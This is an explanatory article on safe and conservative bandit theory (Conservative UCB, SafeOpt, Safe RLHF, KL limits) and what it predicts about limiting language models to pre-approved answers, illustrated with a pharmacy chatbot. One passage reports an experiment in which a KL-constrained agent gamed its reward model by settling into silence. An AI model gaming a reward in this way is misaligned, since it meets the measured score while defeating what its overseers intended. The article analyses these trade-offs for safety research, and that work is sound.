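# Restricting language models to approved responses: what safe bandit theory predicts about harm and helpfulness

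## Menus, bandits and the meaning of bounded harm

Developers can restrict a language model to replies or actions that people have checked beforehand, or they can let it write freely while keeping its behavior close to that of another model they already consider safe. Either way, they give up some usefulness to gain some control over harm. Safe and conservative bandit theory, a branch of machine learning, studies a similar trade-off mathematically. Its algorithms must repeatedly make good choices while respecting a safety threshold, which is either a maximum level of harm or a minimum level of performance.

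Suppose a customer asks two assistants on a pharmacy's website, "Can I drink wine while on my stroke medication?" The first composes its answer word by word, as ordinary chatbots do. The second picks from a menu of 200 answers that pharmacists have checked. When nothing on the menu fits, it uses a fallback, such as a refusal or a handover to a pharmacist.

The wine question comes from Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, an analysis of health chatbots under European medical device law. They point out that a manufacturer can review and clinically validate every scripted reply in advance, but the conversation is stiff and writing the scripts is laborious. A generative model handles far more questions, but nobody can fully validate its answers in advance. They knew of no purely generative chatbot that had obtained a classification under that law.

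The harm the free-writing assistant would do is hard to estimate. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a scoping review, cites a study in which 18% of AI-written discharge summaries had potentially harmful safety issues, though the review includes studies of models as old as ChatGPT-3.5. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) adds that harm from chatbot advice may go unreported, because few people would search a patient's chat history after a catastrophe.

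### The bandit problem

The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several that look the same but pay differently. In the basic version in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and gets a reward between 0 and 1, with no information about what the other arms would have paid. The only way to find out whether another arm is better than the best one so far is to try it, so the algorithm has to explore by spending some rounds on arms it has little data on.

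Regret measures the price of not knowing the best arm from the start. If m is the average reward of the best arm and m(t) the average reward of the arm picked in round t, then

R(T) = T × m − [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(T)].

An algorithm learns, in the useful sense, when regret grows more slowly than T, so that the loss per round shrinks toward zero.

The algorithm puts a confidence interval around each arm's observed average to decide when it has explored enough. After n trials, Slivkins uses a margin of √(2 log T / n) on either side. With T = 10,000 rounds, an arm with 100 trials has a margin of about 0.43, which is almost uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1. After 2,500 trials, the margin is about 0.09. The true average lies inside the interval with very high probability, provided the rewards are independent draws from a distribution that does not change.

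Many problems also have a context, which is information the algorithm receives before it chooses an arm. Slivkins notes that one arm may be great in some contexts and terrible in others, so the algorithm must learn a policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context.

This framework applies fairly directly to a language model. The context is the prompt plus anything else the system has on record about the user, each complete reply is an arm, and the reward is a helpfulness score. Exploration means sending replies whose quality is unknown. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, also describes its training in these terms. Its "bandit environment" presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode.

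The comparison between bandits and free text is weaker when it comes to the number of options. A menu of 200 answers is a bandit with 200 arms. Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10⁸⁰ possible strings, and no system will try each of them once, let alone 2,500 times. Any estimate for a free-text reply has to use data from similar replies, which assumes that similar wording has similar effects.

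### Three kinds of restriction

The tightest restriction allows only responses from a list of finished texts. Daniel, de Chevigny and colleagues (2022), in *Answering Hospital Caregivers' Questions at Any Time*, describe a chatbot of this kind for nurses and other staff at a Paris hospital. Pharmacists verified 32 working documents, and the team turned them into 41 "skills", each with a decision tree that led to an answer, a request for more information or a link to a reliable website. The chatbot did not cover medical devices and referred people with questions about them to the pharmacy.

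A list of actions specifies what kinds of things the system may do but leaves the details open. Suppose the pharmacy assistant may reserve a repeat prescription. The drug, quantity and patient vary from case to case, and whoever approved the action didn't see those details, so the value of the approval depends on the limits placed on them.

The loosest restriction limits how far a new model may depart from a reference model that the developer treats as safe, without listing approved replies. The usual measure of this departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] over the new model's replies, where π(y|x) is the probability that the new model gives reply y to prompt x, and ρ(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same reply. InstructGPT's training applied a KL penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word).

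Closeness in this sense does not bound harm by itself. If the reference model produces some type of output with probability p, a new model can produce only that type with a KL divergence of log(1/p). A budget of 10 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, is therefore enough to make a type of output with a probability of 1 in 22,000 certain. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) reports a similar result in an experiment where an agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With budgets of 10 and 20 nats per episode, the agent used some of its budget early on to settle into mutual silence, which the reward model scored well and which added little further divergence. The silence was harmless, but it was plainly not the behaviour the limit was meant to preserve.

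Retrieval-augmented generation falls between choosing from a list of approved texts and writing freely. The system looks up passages in approved documents, and a model may then summarise or reword them. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite Prof. Valmed, a chatbot of this type, as the first to gain certification in Class IIb, the second-highest European risk class, for supporting diagnosis and treatment decisions. People have approved its sources but not each sentence it may produce.

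### Constraint without learning

Safe bandit algorithms such as Conservative UCB and SafeOpt explore under a safety constraint and use what they observe to choose better later. A fixed menu has the same constraint but cannot improve. Mediocre answers stay on it even if they repeatedly disappoint users, and no new answers are added.

The algorithm in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) starts from a baseline, an arm whose reward is already known to be acceptable. The paper notes that no policy can guarantee safety without some such assumption. The algorithm then mixes the baseline with a small amount of an untested arm, small enough that the mixture stays above the safety threshold. Each observation improves the estimates for other arms, so the safe set, the arms that can be certified as safe on current evidence, expands. Expected regret grows no faster than √T × log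 T. The method requires arms that are points in space, like proportions in a combination of treatments, and a reward that is linear in those proportions. It can't be applied in the same way to a language model's answers to a patient, because two answers can't be mixed in proportions.

With a menu, people have to update the answers, although the software that matches questions to answers may learn from use, as Daniel and colleagues' software did. They suggest that a pharmacy intern read the unanswered questions every week and add the missing information, and 7 of their 20 testers asked for more content. The weekly review finds gaps, but it misses questions that got a fluent, approved and wrong answer, because they aren't on the list of unanswered questions.

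### What a menu costs

Coverage, written c, is the share of requests for which the menu holds a suitable item. The basic accounting is then

average helpfulness = c × (quality of menu answers) + (1 − c) × (quality of the fallback).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the menu covers 70% of requests, its answers are worth 0.9 each, and the fallback used for the rest is worth 0.1. The average is then 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. If the same system would average 0.85 when writing freely, the restriction reduces helpfulness by 0.19 per request. The total loss is 1,900 over 10,000 requests, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of requests because the system doesn't learn.

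The menu answers in this example are better than free generation (0.9 against 0.85), but the system still does worse overall. It would need coverage of about 94% to match free generation. Alternatively, it could use a better fallback. At 70% coverage, a fallback worth 0.73 would close almost the entire gap. A quick handover to a pharmacist might well be worth that much, but a bare refusal would not.

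In *Artificial intelligence-based conversational agent to support medication prescribing*, Preininger, South and colleagues (2020) studied a real system of this type, IBM's Watson Assistant inside Micromedex, a drug database that clinical editors maintain. Users typed a question and the software mapped it to a topic in the database. Pharmacists reviewed 400 consecutive questions and judged 288 of them answerable (72% coverage). The software linked 231 of the 288 to the right topic (80%). It mapped 57 questions wrongly (14% of the 400), and in 12 cases it returned a topic when the correct output was "unavailable".

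Those errors are mis-selections, in which the system chooses an approved item that is wrong or harmful in that situation. The formula includes them in "quality of menu answers" without showing them separately, yet they can matter more than coverage. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and the fallback 0.1, and every unanswerable question gets the fallback, the Micromedex figures give an average of 0.61. If a wrong answer instead counts as −1, because it does as much harm as a right one does good, the average drops to 0.46 with coverage unchanged. The matching software dates from 2018, and a current language model would probably make fewer such errors.

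A restricted chatbot may also fail to answer questions that its approved material covers. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) tested retrieval chatbots limited to a vetted Japanese information site on 62 cancer questions, chosen so that the site covered exactly half. The GPT-4 version answered 22 questions, and the reviewing clinicians found no hallucinations, which the study defined as invented, unsupported or medically risky statements. But it left nine of the covered questions unanswered. The GPT-3.5 version answered 30 of the 31 covered questions, and two of its answers contained hallucinations. The more cautious version therefore gave up good answers as well as bad ones. Without the restriction, both models answered every question and hallucinated in about 40% of cases, though GPT-4 is now old, so the 40%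 figure is weak evidence about current systems.

### Harm belongs to the prompt and the reply together

The harm a reply does depends on the prompt it answers, so it is dangerous to treat harm as a property of the text alone, as we have treated quality so far. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) defines harm as a cost that depends on both the prompt x and the response y, which we write as h(x, y). For example, a reviewer would find nothing to strike out in "Yes, that is fine", but as a reply to "Can I double my dose tonight?" it could put someone in hospital.

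Marsfeldt and colleagues describe a subtler case. Advice to exercise and eat healthily suits most people but can be inappropriate for someone with anorexia nervosa. Users with and without the condition may type the same words, so the x in h(x, y) has to include facts about the person, which the system may not have.

Approving a text y in isolation bounds harm only if h(x, y) stays below the threshold for every prompt x that could trigger it. Pharmacists could help meet this condition by narrowing the range of prompts that trigger each text, or by having the assistant ask a question first, as Watson Assistant did when a user's intent was unclear. They could also write the exceptions into the text, though an answer that is safe for everybody tends to be vaguer and so less useful to the person who asked. Checking 200 answers against 500 kinds of situation would mean reviewing 100,000 pairs.

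### Four meanings of "bounded harm"

The weakest common claim is that harm is bounded on average. Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's preferences between replies), learns one score for helpfulness and another for harm. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below a threshold, usually zero. Du and colleagues explain that the problem is hard to solve with neural networks if every possible response must stay below the threshold, so they and many others limit the average instead. An average limit can still allow many harmful replies. For example, if harm scores run from −1 to 1, and every tenth reply scores 1, the worst possible, while the rest score −0.2, the average is −0.08 and the model meets a threshold of zero.

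A bound at each step rules out this kind of offsetting. Bandit theory includes both cumulative and per-step bounds. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company whose cumulative revenue must never fall more than 10% below its usual level. Their constraint applies to the running total, so gains from good rounds can offset a loss in a bad one. That makes sense for revenue but much less sense for patients, since the person who gets a bad answer gains nothing from the good answers that others received. Khezeli and Bitar instead require the chosen arm's expected reward to clear the threshold in every round, although a single outcome can still fall below it.

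Their requirement holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so harm is bounded with high probability. The strength of this guarantee depends on whether the probability applies to each round or to the whole run. A 1% risk in each round allows about ten failures in 1,000 rounds. To be 99% sure of no failure in the whole run, it is enough for the risks of all the rounds to add up to no more than 1%, or 0.001% per round if divided equally.

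*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a high-probability guarantee to Safe RLHF. The method trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average harm. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The δ in this guarantee is the chance that the procedure passes a model whose average harm is too high, not the chance that a given reply is harmful, so the model with the terrible tenth reply could pass here too. The guarantee also assumes that the learned harm score is accurate. That score is part of the safety model, the assumptions and estimates used to predict whether an option is safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a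 later method that constrains the distribution of harm scores instead of only the average.

Certainty is the strongest claim, and a menu makes it certain that only text from the list goes out, if the software works as designed. To be certain about harm, every possible pair of prompt and reply must also be acceptable, and the reviewers must be right about each one. Pharmacists could perhaps check that for a few answers behind buttons with fixed labels. Once customers can type whatever they like, the outcome depends on software that matches questions to answers and can make errors, so the claim about harm becomes probabilistic again.

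## Conservative UCB: the cost of never falling far below a baseline

Wu and colleagues imagine a company that could protect its revenue by never changing its landing page, much as a frozen menu protects users from untested replies. But its manager suspects a different page would earn more, and ordinary bandit algorithms experiment heavily at first. Wu and colleagues work out how the company can experiment without ever falling far below what the current page would have earned, and how much revenue it gives up by being this cautious.

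### A floor under the running total

The company can choose between a baseline and K other arms. It knows the baseline's expected reward, μ0, because it has used the baseline for a long time. The other arms also have expected rewards between 0 and 1, but the company has to learn them from noisy outcomes. If μ(s) is the expected reward of the arm it plays in round s, the constraint is

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ0 × t, for every round t.

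Here α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to risk, so its 10% limit means α = 0.1. Because the constraint applies in every round, the company can't lose heavily in January and make it up by December.

The budget is the left side of this inequality minus the right side. The constraint holds as long as the budget isn't negative.

For the pharmacy assistant, the baseline could be the answer that pharmacists have approved for a common question. The other arms would be new answers drafted by a language model.

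### Nine baseline rounds for one trial

Conservative UCB adds a safety check to UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), a standard algorithm that always plays the arm whose confidence interval reaches highest. An interval can reach high because the arm is good or because the algorithm has little data on it, so UCB keeps trying uncertain arms until the data rule them out. In each round, Conservative UCB goes through four steps:

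1. It computes a confidence interval for every arm from the outcomes so far.
2. It proposes the arm with the highest upper bound, as UCB would.
3. It estimates what the budget would be after playing that arm. To be cautious, it values every trial of a non-baseline arm, past or proposed, at that arm's current lower bound.
4. If the estimate is zero or more, it plays the proposed arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

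The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them contain the true means in every round. In that case the real budget is never smaller than the estimate, so the constraint holds throughout.

Suppose μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The floor rises by 0.45 per round and a baseline round earns 0.5, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. An arm without data has a lower bound of 0, so a trial may reduce the budget by 0.45. The algorithm therefore has to play the baseline nine times before its first trial. If it tries the arm in round 10, its guaranteed total after that round is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, which equals the floor of 10 × 0.45. In general, a first trial requires (1 − α)/α baseline rounds, which is 4 for α = 0.2 and 99 for α = 0.01.

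One trial gives very little information about an arm, so the algorithm must return to the baseline before the next trial. With the confidence intervals that Wu and colleagues use in their simulation, an arm with a true mean of 0.6 needs about 48 trials before its lower bound rises above 0. Until then, each trial requires nine more baseline rounds, so only about 100 of the first 1,000 rounds go to new arms.

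### What the constraint adds to regret

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and has regret of order

O(√(nKL) + KL/(αμ0)).

The O means "up to a constant factor", n is the number of rounds and K is the number of arms besides the baseline. L comes from the width of the confidence intervals. It grows with the logarithm of K/δ and extremely slowly with n. The first term is the regret UCB would have without the constraint, and the second is the regret added by staying above the floor. The first term grows with √n while the second barely grows, so over a long run the constraint adds only a small part of the total regret.

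A lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm that keeps its expected total above the floor, there is some set of arms on which its expected regret is at least the larger of K/(51.5 × αμ0) and √(Kn)/7.2. These are the same two terms without L and with much smaller constants. The proof compares a world where every alternative is slightly worse than the baseline with worlds where one alternative is slightly better. An algorithm that tries an arm rarely enough to be safe in the first world can't reliably detect when that arm is the better one. The proof uses the floor only in the last round, so the lower bound also applies to a company that only needs its total to be above the floor at the end.

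The obvious alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until the budget could absorb the largest total loss that UCB is likely to suffer over the whole run, then switches to UCB for good. If that loss is R, building up the budget takes R/(αμ0) rounds. Each of those rounds may lose some reward compared with the best arm, so the constraint can multiply regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ0), which is 20 in the example. With Conservative UCB, the constraint only adds a term to the regret. With four arms and 10,000 rounds, R is about 680 even if the constant in the formula for R is just 1, so BudgetFirst would need about 13,500 rounds of baseline play and the run would end before it tried another arm.

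### A simulation, and a bound that is too loose to describe it

The simulation in *Conservative Bandits* has a baseline with a mean of 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse arms at 0.4. Wu and colleagues averaged about 4,000 runs for each setting. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB, and a version that estimated the baseline's mean, μ0, did only a little worse than the version given its value. A competing algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds because it is designed to satisfy the constraint only at the end.

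An operator who never explores loses 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 per round in this setting, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Conservative UCB ought to beat that, but the theorem doesn't show it. In its detailed form, the penalty for the constraint is

(6L/(αμ0)) × (the sum, over the K arms, of Δ0/max{Δi, Δ0 − Δi}),

where Δi is the gap between the best arm and arm i, and Δ0 is the same gap for the baseline. The baseline's gap is 0.1, the best arm's is 0 and each of the worse arms has a gap of 0.2, so the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. With δ = 1/n, as in the simulation, L is about 18 and the penalty comes to 5,400. Yet someone who played one of the worst arms in every single round would lose only 2,000. At this horizon the regret bound is uninformative. It doesn't drop below the loss from never exploring until about 74,000 rounds.

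In a rough calculation without noise, where every arm's observed average always equals its true mean, Conservative UCB plays the baseline about 3,400 times, all within roughly the first 4,500 rounds. After that, it has enough budget to behave exactly like UCB.

| Over 10,000 rounds, with α = 0.1 | Regret |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm that keeps to the constraint, on its worst set of arms | 28 |
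| UCB without the constraint (noise-free calculation) | about 180 |
| Conservative UCB (noise-free calculation) | about 500 |
| Baseline in every round | 1,000 |
| One of the worst arms in every round | 2,000 |
| Full upper bound for Conservative UCB | about 6,500 |

So the constraint probably adds around 300 to the regret here, and exploring under it still leads to only half as much regret as not exploring. The theorem's safety floor holds from the first round, however loose the regret bound is.

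### The frozen menu keeps losing

When α = 0, Conservative UCB becomes a frozen menu, because baseline rounds add nothing to the budget and the algorithm never tries anything else. If the menu lacks the best option, the loss of 0.1 per round continues indefinitely and totals 10,000 after 100,000 rounds. An operator who would have accepted α = 0.1 but never explores builds up a budget of 500 over the first 10,000 rounds and uses none of it.

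A menu loses less when it includes something close to the missing best option. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) studies how to pick a short list from a huge set of actions and bounds the expected loss. If the list includes an action similar to the best one, the loss is limited to the differences among similar actions. Otherwise, it can be as large as the gap between the best and worst actions. When a group of similar actions contains the best one with probability q, a list of K draws misses the group with probability (1 − q)^K. For a group that contains the best action 1% of the time and a menu of 200 items, that is about 13%. A fixed menu can therefore do well on common questions and still lose heavily on rare ones, however long it is used.

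### Most of the caution comes from poor estimates

In the simulation, a trial of a 0.4 arm uses up only 0.05 of the budget, which one baseline round would cover. Conservative UCB subtracts 0.45 at first because it has too little data to rule out a larger loss. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, tested how much this overestimate matters by giving one version of the algorithm the exact value of its budget. Its regret was almost the same as that of UCB, so the constraint itself added very little regret.

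Their own algorithm adds up the rewards it has received and subtracts an allowance for luck, instead of valuing every past trial at a lower bound. If the top proposal fails the safety check, the algorithm looks for another promising arm that passes before it resorts to the baseline. They generated 70 problems with ten arms each and ran them for a million rounds. The new algorithm cut regret by more than 51% in every problem. They also studied a weaker constraint that a manager checks only at set times, and regret fell as the checks became less frequent. For instance, a pharmacy could check the budget once a week if it could tolerate a shortfall between checks.

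Past data also help, but how much depends on where they come from. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, uses the fact that two similar options share much of their uncertainty, so the difference between them can be fairly certain even if neither value is. In runs of 200 rounds that started from varied past data, the algorithm played the baseline 88.2% of the time when it bounded the candidate and the baseline separately. Bounding the difference directly reduced this to 19.4%, and also re-evaluating all earlier choices with the latest estimates reduced it to 0.5%. When the past data came only from the baseline, the three figures were 94.1%, 91.8% and 12.1%. A developer whose logs come from a frozen menu is in this second situation, because even years of records about approved answers may contain almost no information about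 answers that were never sent.

### Too many arms

In a language model, K would be the number of possible replies. With α = 0.1, trying each of 200 new answers once takes 1,800 baseline rounds. If each answer needs a trial in each of 500 kinds of situation, the number of baseline rounds rises to 900,000. The algorithm is unusable for the 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, because it could never try them all.

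The usual solution is to describe each action by a list of features and learn a weight for each feature. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the context and the action. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights. It plays the most promising action if the constraint would hold even under the worst weights in that set, and otherwise plays the baseline. The regret bound depends on d instead of the number of actions, which can be infinite. The part of the bound due to the constraint doesn't grow with time. In a simulation with 100 actions and four features, the algorithm never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained version broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds.

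Garcelon and colleagues tested their version on a task closer to choosing from a fixed set of texts. They took 40 jokes that 19,181 people had all rated and described each joke with 35 features derived from the ratings. The algorithm had to learn a new person's taste while staying close to a baseline, the tenth-best joke. It had less than half the regret of the earlier algorithm.

This is encouraging for a recommender, but jokes are an easy case because people had rated every one beforehand and a bad joke does no lasting damage. For new replies, a program would have to compute the features from the words alone, and the weighted sum of those features would have to predict each reply's value correctly. "Take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" are almost the same sentence, so many feature descriptions would place them close together. If the description misses the difference, the set of plausible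 weights doesn't contain the truth and the guarantee no longer applies. Adding features may fix this, but it makes learning slower. Kazerouni and colleagues' bound on the number of baseline rounds has a leading factor of 114 × d², where d is the number of features. That factor is 1,824 for four features and about 480 million for 2,048, a realistic number for a language model's representation of a text.

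The algorithm also needs data on how each reply turned out. A customer may thank the assistant for a wrong answer and end up in hospital the next day. If the system records only the thanks, the lower bound for that answer rises and the algorithm uses it more. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) makes feedback easier to collect, because users only choose between two options. The method continues to learn even when the budget is too low for free exploration, by showing the baseline next to another candidate. It still can't learn about harm that users don't notice when they choose.

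The theorem also assumes that the arms' average rewards don't change. Wu and colleagues analyse another setting, where rewards can change arbitrarily. The floor still holds there, but their bound on the penalty contains 1/(αμ0)² instead of 1/(αμ0), a factor of 400 instead of 20 in the example.

### Three good answers for one disaster

Even with perfect estimates, the constraint protects only the total value of the answers. In the example, an answer worth 0.6 adds 0.15 to the budget, and an answer worth 0, the lowest possible value, removes 0.45. The constraint therefore allows one disastrous answer for every three good ones.

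Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, deliberately use this kind of trade. They give an experimenter a fixed allowance for falling behind a baseline, and every outcome better than the baseline refills it. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) rules out such trades by applying the floor to each round separately, as Khezeli and Bitar do.

The guarantee requires so few baseline rounds partly because helpfulness and harm share one scale from 0 to 1. An answer that puts someone in hospital can't score much lower than one that wastes their time. If the pharmacy scored it at −100 instead, the proof would no longer apply, because it assumes expected rewards between 0 and 1. Rescaling all the scores to fit that range makes the proof valid again, but if the floor stays where it was, the algorithm needs 2,009 baseline rounds before its first trial instead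 of nine. Any untested answer could be the catastrophic one, and the algorithm can guard against this only by hardly ever testing anything. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that results with no violations at all usually assume a limit on the damage from a single step and a baseline that clears the threshold by a known margin.

Nouli and colleagues also consider an allowance for shortfalls that good outcomes don't refill. This prevents good answers from offsetting bad ones, but even an excellent arm gradually uses up the allowance. If outcomes are either 0 or 1 and the baseline averages 0.5, an arm that succeeds 60% of the time uses up 0.2 per round on average.

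A more natural approach for language models is to score helpfulness and harm separately, as Safe RLHF does. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) also treats harm as a constraint rather than as part of the reward. Even with separate scores, caution can still reduce helpfulness. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a method that stayed within the harm limit throughout training produced a less helpful model than one that exceeded the limit during training.

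### From expected to actual outcomes

The constraint in *Conservative Bandits* applies to expected rewards. An arm that returns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise counts as 0.6 in every round, even when it returns 0. A run of bad luck can therefore push the company's actual revenue below the floor without breaking the constraint.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) applies the floor to the rewards the system has actually received. Before each trial, its algorithm, GenCB, checks that the total wouldn't fall below the floor even if the trial returned 0. With μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first trial still has to wait for nine baseline rounds. If it returns 1, the total is then 1.0 above the floor, and GenCB can run two more trials immediately. If it returns 0, GenCB has to play the baseline for another nine rounds. The floor now holds with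 certainty, provided that no reward is below 0 and the baseline's reward is a known constant. The expected regret due to the constraint doesn't grow with the length of the run. In experiments, GenCB played the baseline less often than Conservative UCB because it didn't need pessimistic estimates of past rewards. But the floor still applies to a running total, so good rounds can offset bad ones here too.

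Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the actual cost of each round separately. Their action is a dose between zero and one, for example of a drug, and a higher dose increases the benefit, the side effects and the unpredictability of both. The cost must stay at or below a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ in every round. To ensure this, the algorithm looks for a dose a with

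g(a) × [c + κ√(2 log(1/δ))] ≤ τ,

where c is the patient's expected cost at full dose, κ measures how widely costs vary and g is a known curve that converts the dose into the strength of its effect, from 0 to 1. Since the algorithm doesn't know c, it uses a pessimistic estimate.

The extra term makes the rule much stricter. Suppose c = 0.5, τ = 0.5 and κ = 1. A rule that limits only the expected cost allows the full dose, and about half of the patients then exceed the threshold if the variation is symmetric. With δ = 1%, the new rule allows only about 14% of the full effect. In simulations, the algorithm exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for an algorithm that limited only the expected cost.

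A dose of zero always counts as safe because it has no effect. The algorithm can therefore start without knowing any other safe action, although it learns nothing from rounds with a zero dose. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a refusal, but a refusal can cause harm. A customer who has just taken a double dose of a blood thinner and gets no answer may wait too long to call a doctor.

A text answer also can't be given at partial strength. The pharmacy could send a new answer to only 14% of the customers who ask, which would expose fewer people to it, but each of them would still get the whole answer.

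## SafeOpt: what happens when the safety model is wrong

Conservative UCB allows one disastrous answer for every three good ones because its floor applies to a running total. A pharmacy that wants to protect each customer needs a limit on every answer. Such a limit is strictly stronger because, as Khezeli and Bitar point out, a method that keeps every round above 90% of the baseline also keeps the total above 90%.

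It also makes learning harder. Good rounds can no longer offset the risk of trying an unknown option, so the algorithm needs evidence that an option is safe before trying it. That evidence has to come from other options, together with an assumption about how similar options behave.

### One safe action to start from

*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives each action an expected reward and an expected cost, and requires the cost to stay at or below a threshold τ in every round. The paper calls a known safe action "absolutely necessary" because the limit applies from the first round, when the algorithm has no data.

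Knowing one safe arm doesn't help an algorithm find others if the arms are unrelated. Results from the safe arm don't show whether another arm stays within the limit, and trying that other arm may break the limit. An algorithm that treats the pharmacy's 200 approved answers as 200 unrelated arms can therefore never add a 201st by itself.

Safe linear bandits get around this by treating each action as a list of numbers with a linear cost, so that a small step from the safe action toward a new one changes the cost in proportion. If the safe action costs c0, and C is the highest cost that the data still allow for the new action, the largest safe step is the fraction

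γ = (τ − c0)/(C − c0).

With c0 = 0.05 and τ = 0.10, the algorithm can first go about 5% of the way to the new action, because C starts at 1, the worst possible cost. Once observations lower C to 0.30, it can go 20% of the way, and when C reaches 0.10, it can play the new action outright. It plays the action whose reward could be highest among those certified so far.

The numerator, τ − c0, is the safety gap, and a small one is expensive. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

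(1 + (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)) × d√T,

leaving out logarithms, where r0 is the safe action's reward and d is the length of the list of numbers. For r0 = 0.5, the factor in front is 11 when the gap is 0.05 and 51 when it is 0.01. Some of this is unavoidable. In a long enough run, every algorithm has a regret of at least (1 − r0)/(21 × (τ − c0)²) on some problem, which is about 10 for the larger gap and 238 for the smaller one.

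Suppose a chatbot's safe action is to refuse. If refusing harms 4% of the people who ask and the pharmacy tolerates harm to 5%, the gap is only 0.01.

### Accepting a few violations

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) lets an algorithm use arms before they are proven safe. The algorithm tries every arm once and keeps using an arm as long as the data don't rule out that it is safe. This works for unrelated arms and needs no known safe action at the start. Some users get unsafe options, but the number of such rounds grows only with the logarithm of T.

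If an answer harms 20% of users when the limit is 10%, but is otherwise as good as the best safe answer, the main term of Chen and colleagues' bound allows about 207 uses of it in 10,000 rounds and 311 in a million. For an answer that harms half of its users, it allows about 18 uses in 10,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues have drug trials in mind, where a little extra nausea for a few patients may be acceptable if it helps find a better drug, but that argument is much harder to make if the side effect is a stroke.

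Pacchiano and colleagues also offer a weaker version of their limit, in which the algorithm picks actions at random and only the average harm over its possible choices has to stay below τ. Chen and colleagues object to an earlier version of this idea with a two-arm example. One arm has reward 1/2 and never does harm, and the other has reward 1 and always does. If the limit is 0.1, the best random policy meets it on average by playing the harmful arm with probability 0.1 in each round, so it harms about one patient in ten for as long as it runs.

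Another option is to set the tolerated rate of violations directly. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method that becomes more cautious whenever the observed rate is above the target. It can correct for violations only after they have been observed, so it suits harms that are frequent, visible and mild.

### How SafeOpt enlarges its safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which replaces the linear formula with the looser assumption that similar decisions have similar results. One of its first applications was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad setting can be painful. In a simplified example, the stimulator has one dial, and each setting x has an unknown score f(x), where higher is better. Every setting the therapist tries must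 score at least h = 0.5, and the therapist knows that setting 3 is safe.

The algorithm predicts the scores of untested settings with a Gaussian process, a method for estimating a whole curve from a few noisy measurements. It starts with a probability distribution over possible curves. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), specifies how strongly the scores at two settings are correlated, from 1 for identical settings down to nearly 0 for settings far apart. Each measurement makes the curves that pass far from it less likely. The updated distribution gives each setting an average prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt's lower and upper bounds on the score are μ(x) − β × σ(x) and μ(x) + β × σ(x), where a larger β gives wider, more cautious bounds.

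SafeOpt also needs a maximum slope L, the most that the score can change per notch of the dial. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in it satisfies

(lower bound at x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

If the lower bound at setting 3 is 0.8 and L is 0.2, SafeOpt treats every setting within 1.5 notches of setting 3 as safe, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5.

The algorithm then has to decide which safe setting to test next. Some settings could be the best, because their upper bound is above the highest lower bound found so far. Others may be mediocre but lie near the edge of the safe set, where a good result would certify new settings beyond it. SafeOpt tests whichever setting in these two groups has the widest bounds. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that always tested the safe setting with the highest upper bound. In 100 random problems, each run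 from 100 starting points, the simpler rule did worse on average because it sometimes ignored mediocre settings at the edge and failed to reach better ones beyond it.

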